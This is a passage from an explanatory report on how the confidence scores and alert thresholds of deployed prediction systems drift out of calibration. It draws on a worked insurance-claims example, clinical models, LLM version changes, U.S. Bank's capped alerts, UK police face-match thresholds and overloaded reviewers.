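The average predicted risk of death or hospital admission was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The VA flags the 10% of patients with the highest scores, so no one could detect the change from the number of flags. The share of flagged patients who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The predictions were wrong in the highest risk groups, where they matter most, but AUROC stayed stable.

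The share of flagged patients who receive palliative care, a VA quality measure, hardly changed between 2018 (2.9%) and 2020 (2.8%). But among the flagged patients who received that care, the share who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

### The claims system after drift

Suppose the insurer in the claims example changes its policy terms but does not update its system. The invoices look the same, so the system makes the same decisions with the same scores, but some decisions that were right under the old terms are now wrong.

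| Logged confidence | Claims per week | Accuracy at launch | Accuracy after drift | Errors at launch | Errors after drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 95% | 90% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.85 | 2,500 | 85% | 75% | 375 | 625 |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 70% | 60% | 300 | 400 |
| 0.55 | 500 | 55% | 50% | 225 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 88% | 81% | 1,200 | 1,875 |

The ECE is now 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0675. What the insurer notices depends on which figures it follows:

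| Indicator | At launch | After drift | What the insurer needs to calculate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 | Scores only |
| Low-confidence alerts per week | 1,500 | 1,500 | Scores only |
| Alert precision | 35% | 43% | Outcomes of alerted claims |
| Share of errors caught | 44% | 35% | Outcomes from a sample of all claims |
| Errors outside the alerts | 675 | 1,225 | Outcomes from a sample of unalerted claims |
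| ECE | 0 | 0.0675 | Outcomes from a sample of all claims |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.70 | Outcomes from a sample of all claims |

A stable confidence distribution and a stable alert count are not evidence that calibration is stable, because both depend only on the scores, while calibration depends on how the scores relate to outcomes. Alert precision is misleading here because it rises. Reviewers now find 650 errors among the 1,500 alerts instead of 525, so a manager could easily conclude that the alerts have improved. The increase occurred only because errors have become more common everywhere.

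The weekly sample of 200 unreviewed claims would help detect the rise in their error rate from 7.9% to 14.4%. At the higher rate, an alert set at 28 errors would fire in about three weeks out of five.

The four bands have kept their order, and the claims at 0.55 are still most worth reviewing. Whether drift preserves the ranking depends on its cause.

### Changed inputs

A change in the mix of cases can be enough to make confidence scores inaccurate. In the earlier example, the 0.85 band contained 1,500 dental claims (93% correct) and 1,000 physiotherapy claims (73% correct). If a new group contract reverses the two counts, accuracy in the band falls from 85% to 81%, even though the system handles each type of claim as well as before. Counting claims by type would reveal the change in mix without any outcome data.

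Calibration suffers more when inputs are unlike anything in the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. The paper also tested temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled cases. This gave a low ECE on undistorted and slightly distorted pictures, but the ECE rose significantly under stronger distortion. A good calibration result at launch is therefore weak evidence that confidence scores will be well calibrated a year later for invoices that arrive as blurred phone photographs.

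Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, degraded less under strong distortion, though they still lost accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the size of a single network did not bring the same benefit.

Distorted inputs can also damage the ranking, because blurred invoices with undeservedly high scores mix with clear invoices that deserve theirs.

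### Changed frequency of outcomes

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, gives the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. In a hospital where 20% do, it may predict too little risk. Suppose that patients with sepsis have the same symptoms and test results in both hospitals, and so do patients without it. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the error:

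actual odds = predicted odds × (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = predicted odds × 2.25

A patient scored at 0.30 has predicted odds of 0.43. Multiplying these by 2.25 gives odds of 0.96, or a probability of 0.49. The factor is the same for every patient, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same even though the scores are now wrong.

Davis and colleagues (2017) described a similar pattern in models that predict kidney injury in hospital. They built the models on VA admissions from 2003 and tested them on later admissions up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Patients also became older and took different medicines, so the lower rate may not fully explain the change. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*,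 a thesis comparing seven modelling methods on VA admissions, reports less calibration drift in random forests and neural networks than in regressions.

Newer studies have found the same combination elsewhere. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later rounds of the same American health survey. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ECE had risen from 0.007 to 0.035, and there were 21% fewer cases than it predicted. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that the actual odds among more recent patients were about a third higher than predicted. The calibration slope, which measures how steeply actual log-odds rise with predicted log-odds, was 0.994, close to the ideal of 1, so a single factor, like the 2.25 in the sepsis example, would have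 removed most of the error.

In a test on past credit data, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.071 to 0.081 for three types of model in a later period. Remapping the scores using outcomes from that period cut the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029. This shows that the scores were off because the probability scale no longer matched the frequency of outcomes. A lender could not have used this correction at the time because it would not yet have had those outcomes.

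The credit study also shows why an auditor needs calibration figures from launch. The random forest's calibration slope was about 0.58 on data like those it learned from, and about 0.64 in the later period. An auditor who saw only the later figure could mistake the poor calibration for drift.

In the VA study, 19 inputs also shifted, mostly in 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic moved many office visits to telehealth. Kolla and colleagues refitted the model without those inputs, and the drift did not shrink. This suggests that the lower rate of deaths and admissions was the more important cause, although the study did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed too.

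### A changed relation between inputs and outcomes

The new policy terms in the claims example are a change of this kind, which checks on the inputs cannot detect.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, is a real example. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the model's average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The recorded inputs evidently indicated sicker patients, yet fewer of them died, probably because care improved. A hospital that monitored only the inputs would have expected more deaths and had no reason to think the predictions were increasingly too high.

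A model can be poorly calibrated on later cases even when no significant change is found in its inputs or the outcome rate. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested its model on 152 later patients and found no significant change in the model's six inputs or in the proportion of patients with the condition. The AUROC was 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58, so high predictions were too high and low ones too low. With only 152 patients, the tests could have missed moderate changes, and some of the miscalibration may date from the model's development.

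The ranking of cases by confidence score stays accurate if a change affects every case in proportion, as when surgery becomes safer for everyone. It becomes less accurate if the change affects only some cases, as when new policy terms apply only to physiotherapy. The decision on a physiotherapy claim scored 0.85 may then be less likely to be right than the decision on a dental claim scored 0.70.

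### A new version behind the same interface

A rented language model's confidence scores can lose calibration even if the operator's cases stay the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the token probabilities for the start of the reply. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, and the providers they contacted would not share details.

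The method costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training. It is so sensitive that it also reacts to changes in software or hardware. It cannot show whether calibration suffered. It also requires token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

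A score can mean something very different after a change of model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right 55% of the time. That upgrade improved calibration. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider might also switch to a lighter model at busy times. Calibration could then get worse.

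A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The insurer's own developers can cause the same problem by changing the prompt. Language models give higher confidence scores to an answer presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured this effect in six open models. Confidence stated as a percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own than when the user supplied it, and the difference ranged from 1.5 to 35 points across the models. If a new prompt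 template moved the draft decision from the user's message to the model's, a claim's score could rise from 0.70 to 0.88 and pass the threshold, although the decision was the same.

After an update, the operator cannot easily tell which cases got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals including how far a model's probabilities moved on each item. On one set of programming problems, this signal identified the newly failed items with an AUROC of 0.80 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, but only 0.59 for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The insurer therefore has to label new cases after every version change, and it cannot assume that the confidence values or their ranking carried over.

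### Post-training that raises accuracy and harms calibration

New versions of a language model often differ in their post-training, the stage that teaches a base model, which only continues text, to follow instructions. This stage can worsen calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known early account of this effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise it as finding that training on human feedback hurt calibration even where accuracy improved.

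The 2026 experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separate the training from the chat format that usually comes with it. They tested the base and post-trained versions of the same six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. These are the averages over the six models:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
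| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The training accounts for most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format adds a little. The loss varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 in the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma 3 model. An insurer choosing between versions by accuracy alone would have picked the worse-calibrated one every time.

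*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models tend to be calibrated and why later training can undo this. Base models learn by minimising a loss that penalises them for giving the actual text a low probability. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a 70% probability on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from that answer would lower the loss, so training should remove the gap if the model can easily learn the correction. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower the loss, but they assume that base models learn these corrections. Training that rewards preferred answers uses a different objective, so it need not close the gap.

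They tested the idea in more than 650 evaluations, using the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed in meaning as the confidence score. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In a cleaner comparison of three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the version trained on example answers were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

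Written reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making scores underconfident. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. An insurer that logs agreement between runs as a confidence score might therefore get scores that are too low when it lets the model reason before answering.

Post-training does not always raise the ECE. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further reinforcement learning lowered it slightly, to 0.135, because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which was still too high. The AUROC barely changed. Training directly on preferences also lowered the ECE but reduced the AUROC to 0.785, so the scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on suitable example answers, by contrast, could restore calibration.

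### Interventions that prevent the predicted outcome

A prediction can also look wrong because somebody acted on it. Suppose a hospital's model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of readmission. Nurses call them all, and 20 return instead of 40. The log now shows a predicted risk of 40% and a readmission rate of 20%, although the prediction was right for what would have happened without the calls. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this pattern for readmissions, as well as the opposite pattern, in which a prediction brings about the outcome it forecasts.

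The apparent ranking can also be wrong. If the nurses call only patients above 0.30, the patients at 0.40 end up with a 20% readmission rate while untreated patients at 0.25 keep their rate of 25%, so the higher-risk group looks safer. If the hospital then recalibrates the model by mapping 0.40 to 0.20, those patients drop below the threshold, nobody calls them, and 40 of them return. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that naive updating on such data can make a model worse. To avoid this, the hospital needs to log every call so that it can tell treated patients from untreated ones.

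Claims decisions are less exposed to this, because the policy determines whether a refusal is correct, and a phone call does not change that. But people can still adapt to the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their financial details to get a better credit score. The survey writes D(θ) for the distribution of cases after a model with parameters θ is deployed. The launch test uses cases from before deployment, while the log records cases from D(θ). If clinics learn which wording on an invoice gets a claim paid, that wording will soon be a poorer sign that the claim is valid.

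### Where input monitoring gives an early warning

Ovadia and colleagues had to distort their images artificially. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time.

| System | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
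|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration of inpatients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C, support for diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D, risk from medical images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration clearly deteriorated in the first six months, while AUROC hardly changed. System D lost more ranking ability than A and B, but its slope changed less.

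Kopanitsa compared possible warning signs of calibration loss. A higher share of empty input fields at the time of prediction was associated with worse calibration in all four systems, and data delays were associated with it in three. Changes in patient demographics had little association with calibration. In system A, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for demographics. The missing fields were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes, so the model had less information than it did during validation.

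These signs appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration. The hospital could measure them immediately, whereas outcomes took one to three days for system A and two to eight weeks for system C. The study has a single author, covers unnamed systems at one organisation, and shows associations rather than causes, but it is good evidence that an input monitor can give early warning of problems in the data supply.

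The insurer could use the same signals. If a clinic's new software stopped sending treatment codes, the share of invoices with an empty code field would rise within a day, long before an appeal like the one over claim 48213 could reveal an error. That rise would justify labeling a fresh sample of claims immediately. The new policy terms, however, leave every field filled in, so the same monitor would show no change while weekly errors rose to 1,875.

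## How workload leads organisations to move thresholds and cap alerts

At ten minutes each, the claims system's 1,500 weekly low-confidence alerts take 250 hours to review, or about seven full-time jobs. If the insurer has too few reviewers, it can hire more, improve the system so that fewer claims need checking, or change the rule for what counts as an alert. Changing the rule takes a minute and doesn't change the model. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 removes the 1,000 alerts at 0.70 and leaves the 500 at 0.55.

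The cut does not affect calibration. If the insurer had made it at launch, every score would still have matched the accuracy of the decisions and the ECE would still have been zero, so an auditor who tested only the scores would have found nothing wrong. But the share of errors caught would have fallen from 44% to 19%. Before the cut, every decision without an alert was at least 85% likely to be right, and after it some would have been only 70% likely.

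Organisations can also reduce alerts by capping the number per month, blocking repeat alerts about the same person, leaving alerts unopened or switching them off. The effect of lowering a threshold depends on the system. The claims system raises an alert when confidence is low, so lowering its threshold produces fewer alerts. Systems that look for suspicious payments or matching faces raise an alert when a score is high, so lowering their threshold produces more alerts.

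### Capped alerts at U.S. Bank

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank based the scope of its search for such transactions on the size of its staff. The bank's monitoring software, Searchspace, ran 22 queries on its transaction data, each a rule for spotting signs of suspicious activity. Because these rules did not log confidence scores, the case is evidence about alert limits but not about calibration.

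From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a certain number of alerts each month, and it capped the six queries that produced the most. For much of that time it had only 25 to 30 investigators. It still had 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee noted that the number of alerts investigators worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin".

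From 2007 the bank ran below-threshold tests, which could show what the caps missed. Investigators reviewed a sample of cases from immediately below the alert limits, which nobody would normally have looked at. In November 2011 the staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests had led to a suspicious activity report.

That is a very high rate for cases just outside the limit. Under the cost rule, the insurer in the claims example stops reviewing at the point where one decision in five is wrong, whereas at U.S. Bank half the cases tested just outside the limit were reportable. The tests could not show how many reportable transactions the bank missed in total, because the reportable share was probably lower among cases further below the limits. A report also records only a suspicion of crime.

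Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more cases. Instead, the bank ended the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the results showed a continuing problem that the bank was failing to address. After that, the bank could still count its alerts and the reports they led to, but it no longer collected evidence about the cases the caps excluded.

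The bank also limited alerts with a 90-day rule. Once an account had triggered an alert, it could not trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious its later transactions looked and whether or not the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. Investigators also left many alerts unopened. In a review of wire transfers in June 2013, more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, had triggered alerts, and the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity.

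Managers hid the caps from people who could have objected. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had warned it several times against limiting its monitoring to suit staffing levels. In 2012 the bank hired new officials to run the programme, and their predecessors told them that the regulators knew about the monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 employees listed the caps as a risk in a draft presentation for the chief executive, but the chief compliance officer removed the references. The OCC also wanted an independent check of the software, but the employee who managed it wrote the validation himself, and a colleague signed it after reading the documentation.

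The bank later reviewed some of the transactions it had missed. Alert suppression alone accounted for 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. With other failures, such as not monitoring money transfers by non-customers, the total was 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million. The reviews covered only six-month periods, so the true number of missed reports was higher. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, which also covered the other violations. It later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

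### Face-match thresholds on the UK Police National Database

British police lowered a facial recognition threshold because they wanted more results. Officers use the Police National Database to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The software returns photographs that score above a similarity threshold, so a higher threshold gives fewer possible matches.

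In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the facial recognition system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had found the bias. According to internal documents cited by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

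According to the documents, the change reduced bias but also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a tactic that used to work now gave "results of limited benefit".

Whether the police were right depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives some idea. The laboratory took pictures of 401 people and searched for them among about 180,000 photographs, at several thresholds:

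| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, if not in the database | False match, White people | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

On these pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and about 7% of the correct ones. If police searches behaved the same way, most of the lost leads would have been wrong, and the police would have had little reason to complain. But the test pictures were generally good, and CCTV stills are often worse. The laboratory notes that image quality can change the scores and that users may need to adjust the threshold to suit their images. With blurred pictures, a strict threshold could well discard many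 correct matches.

The fall from 56% to 14% includes both lost correct matches and avoided false ones, so it is not enough to settle the question. The police could have followed up a sample of the searches that no longer returned a match, much as U.S. Bank did with cases below its limits, but Wilding and Boffey report no such check.

The chiefs' council and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use. The government's *Summary* states that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. This suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which the software needed to reach that rate in the laboratory's test. At 0.80, a search with a picture of a Black woman who was not in the database gave a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a White woman.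 The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which makes false matches more likely. A false match may turn someone in the custody photographs into a suspect.

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It added that trained officers carefully review all results before anyone takes further action. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

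The bias became public only in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Newer software was another possible remedy, besides a higher threshold. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police version dates from 2020. Its maker, Cognitec, has released several updates since then and says that they improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. The police may therefore have faced a choice between fairness and leads partly because they were using an old model.

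The replacement has taken longer than planned. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected it to be operational in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, states that forces can start to introduce it in 2027. The government also plans a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

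The police inspectorate has since examined these searches. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, gives a second-hand account of the findings. It reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% before the threshold went up, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of search. According to CaraComp, inspectors also found that some officers relied too much on possible matches and that forces did not always record their searches. If so, human review is a weaker safeguard than the Home Office's assurance implies.

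### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

The number of alerts can also rise suddenly without any change to the threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. The study compared the number of alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, with the same threshold in both periods. It counted at most one alert per patient per day.

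| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

Two weeks later, the number of alerts had reached 1,504 a day. The University of Michigan's hospital had paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

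The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so these figures do not show that it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Removing healthier patients raises the share of patients with an alert but not the number of alerts. If the same 953 alerts had come from 6,634 patients, the share would have been 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients, more false alarms, or both.

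Nurses had the same extra work either way. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short. They add that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so that response may not have suited COVID-19 patients even when the alert was right.

The study also shows why a threshold is easier to monitor than a cap. With a fixed threshold, the number of alerts rose when the patients changed, and the nurses and researchers could see the increase. If the hospitals had capped alerts at 950 a day, the number would have stayed level. Similarly, when suspicious activity doubles under a cap like U.S. Bank's, the number of alerts stays the same while the number of missed cases grows.

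### When a capacity limit is justified

Before the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN had told banks that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless. That position is reasonable where the law requires a report on every suspicious transaction above a certain amount, since a shortage of investigators does not remove the duty. Limits are easier to justify elsewhere, because unread alerts don't protect anyone and reviewers with too many alerts may check each one less carefully. If U.S. Bank had removed its caps without hiring more staff, it would only have had more unopened alerts.

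Reviewers can catch more errors when alerts are limited than when the queue is overfull. Suppose the insurer, after the drift in its claims, can review only 500 of its 1,500 weekly alerts. If reviewers open them in the order they arrive, they see about a third of the 650 errors, or 217. If they start with the lowest scores, they review the 500 claims scored 0.55 and find 250 errors.

But the insurer can rank the queue without changing the threshold. It then still logs 1,500 alerts, 1,000 of them marked "not reviewed", so anyone who reads the log can see the backlog and take a sample from it. If the insurer cuts the threshold to 0.60 instead, reviewers open the same 500 claims and find the same 250 errors, but the other 1,000 claims look like ordinary automatic decisions, and the log no longer shows that reviewers are short of time. This is a good reason to prefer a ranked queue to a lower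 threshold whenever the shortage is temporary.

Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 in response to an emergency, when it could not have found more nurses. U.S. Bank kept its caps for at least five years because they allowed it to employ fewer investigators. An organisation that sets its own staffing budget chooses how many reviewers it has. If it could afford to review more cases and the reviews would be worth their cost, keeping the limit is a decision to accept more errors, and somebody should take responsibility for it. A limit introduced for a temporary shortage should therefore have an end date.

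The organisation should publish the reason for a limit as well as log it. Some police forces do this for live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, South Wales Police use a threshold of 0.64 and allow a lower one only "with a full rationale". Essex Police explain their threshold in several paragraphs on a public page. The chiefs' council had written reasons for its reversal on the custody database, but the public learned of them only through journalists.

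Organisations should measure what a limit excludes as well as write down the reasons for it. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests were a good way to do this, and they took little work because investigators needed to review only a sample. Such tests should continue for as long as the limit is in place. They should also cover both kinds of error, because in police searches a lower threshold puts more innocent people among the possible matches, while a higher one misses more suspects.

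The results then have to reach someone who can act on them. At U.S. Bank, the employees who wanted lower thresholds lacked the authority to change them, and the managers with that authority ended the tests. The chiefs' council had the authority and changed the threshold twice in about a month, but the data protection regulator did not know there was a problem. A limit is easier to defend if the person who answers for missed errors can change it without approval from the person who pays for the reviewers.

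### The claims system after a threshold cut

After the drift, the claims system makes 1,875 errors a week instead of 1,200. The claims manager has not noticed, but she knows her reviewers are behind, so she lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60.

| Indicator | At launch, threshold 0.80 | After drift, threshold 0.80 | After drift, threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
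| Alerts per week | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Review time per week | 250 hours | 250 hours | 83 hours |
| Errors among alerted claims | 525 | 650 | 250 |
| Alert precision | 35% | 43% | 50% |
| Share of errors caught | 44% | 35% | 13% |
| Errors outside the alerts | 675 | 1,225 | 1,625 |
| Error rate outside the alerts | 7.9% | 14.4% | 17.1% |

Only 250 of 1,875 errors now raise an alert, although the first five rows make the change look like a success. Reviewers spend a third as much time as before, and half of the claims they open are wrong, compared with about a third at launch. Precision rose because the remaining alerts come from the least accurate band.

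The drift and the cut also make each other harder to see. Suppose the manager documents her decision properly and estimates its effect from the launch figures. She would expect 300 more errors to go through each week, for a total of 975 outside the alerts, but the real total is 1,625. Although she made it in good faith, her log entry would be far too low because it relies on a calibration test whose results no longer hold.

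The financial case for the cut is also poor. At 0.70, 40% of decisions are now wrong. If each error causes a €50 loss and reviews correct every error, checking these 1,000 claims would cost €10,000 a week and prevent €20,000 in losses. By not checking them, the insurer saves the €10,000 in wages, while claimants bear part of the €20,000 in losses.

Claim 48213, the wrongly refused physiotherapy claim, had a score of 0.70, so under the new threshold no reviewer would see it before the refusal went out. Whether its risk-situation alert still fires depends on how the rule is worded. If the alert applies to refusals of treatment "below the threshold", it disappears along with the low-confidence alert, even though nobody decided that such refusals were less risky. If the rule names a fixed score of 0.80, the alert still fires. The insurer should therefore give risk-situation alerts their own limits,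 so that a change meant to save review time does not switch them off.

A below-threshold test would quickly reveal the problem. In the claims system, it would sample cases just above the new threshold, at 0.70. A random 100 of them would contain about 40 errors, compared with the 30 expected from the launch figures, and would take 17 hours to review. The weekly sample of 200 unreviewed claims would also help, because it would now contain about 34 errors on average, and the alert set at 28 would fire in roughly nine weeks out of ten.

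However, that sample takes 33 hours of review a week, compared with 83 for the alerts. A manager who is still short of staff will be tempted to cut the sample next, and the insurer would then have no regular measurement of errors outside its alerts.

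## How overloaded reviewers distort the recorded outcomes

In many decision logs, the reviewer's verdict is the only evidence that a decision was right or wrong. Appeals are slow, and few organisations pay a second person to check the first. A tired or rushed reviewer lets wrong decisions through, and the log then counts them as correct. Anyone who later compares the confidence scores with those verdicts is using a looser standard than when reviewers were rested and had enough time.

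Methods for setting review thresholds often don't account for reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes that reviewers' labels are always correct and leaves reviewer error to future work. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' conformal method relies on the same assumption.

### The claims system with hurried reviewers

After the threshold cut, the insurer's reviewers receive 500 claims a week, all logged at 0.55, and 250 of those decisions are wrong. Suppose the reviewers are still behind and spend four minutes on each claim instead of ten, as Reviewer 17 did on claim 48213. They overturn 150 of the wrong decisions and uphold the other 100, along with all 250 correct ones.

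| 500 claims logged at 0.55 | True value | Value from reviewers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 250 | 350 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Apparent fault of the score | 0.05 too high | 0.15 too low |
| Alert precision | 50% | 30% |
| Score after recalibration | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The system is slightly overconfident on these claims, but the reviewers' labels make it look badly underconfident. If the insurer recalibrated on them, it would raise the score to 0.70 when it should lower it to 0.50. That would put the claims above the 0.60 threshold, so no reviewer would see them, and the 150 errors that hurried reviewers still catch each week would also go through.

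The trend in the overturn rate is also misleading. At launch, careful reviewers would have overturned 225 of these 500 decisions, or 45%. The hurried reviewers overturn 30%, so the system seems to have improved even though it now gets more of these claims wrong.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, depends on the reviewers as much as on the system. If a is the system's accuracy on the reviewed cases, r the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn, and w the share of correct decisions that they overturn by mistake, then

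override rate = (1 − a) × r + a × w

The log gives the left side, and the right side has three unknowns. Very different situations therefore produce the insurer's 30%:

| System's accuracy | Wrong decisions overturned | Correct decisions overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 22% | 30% |

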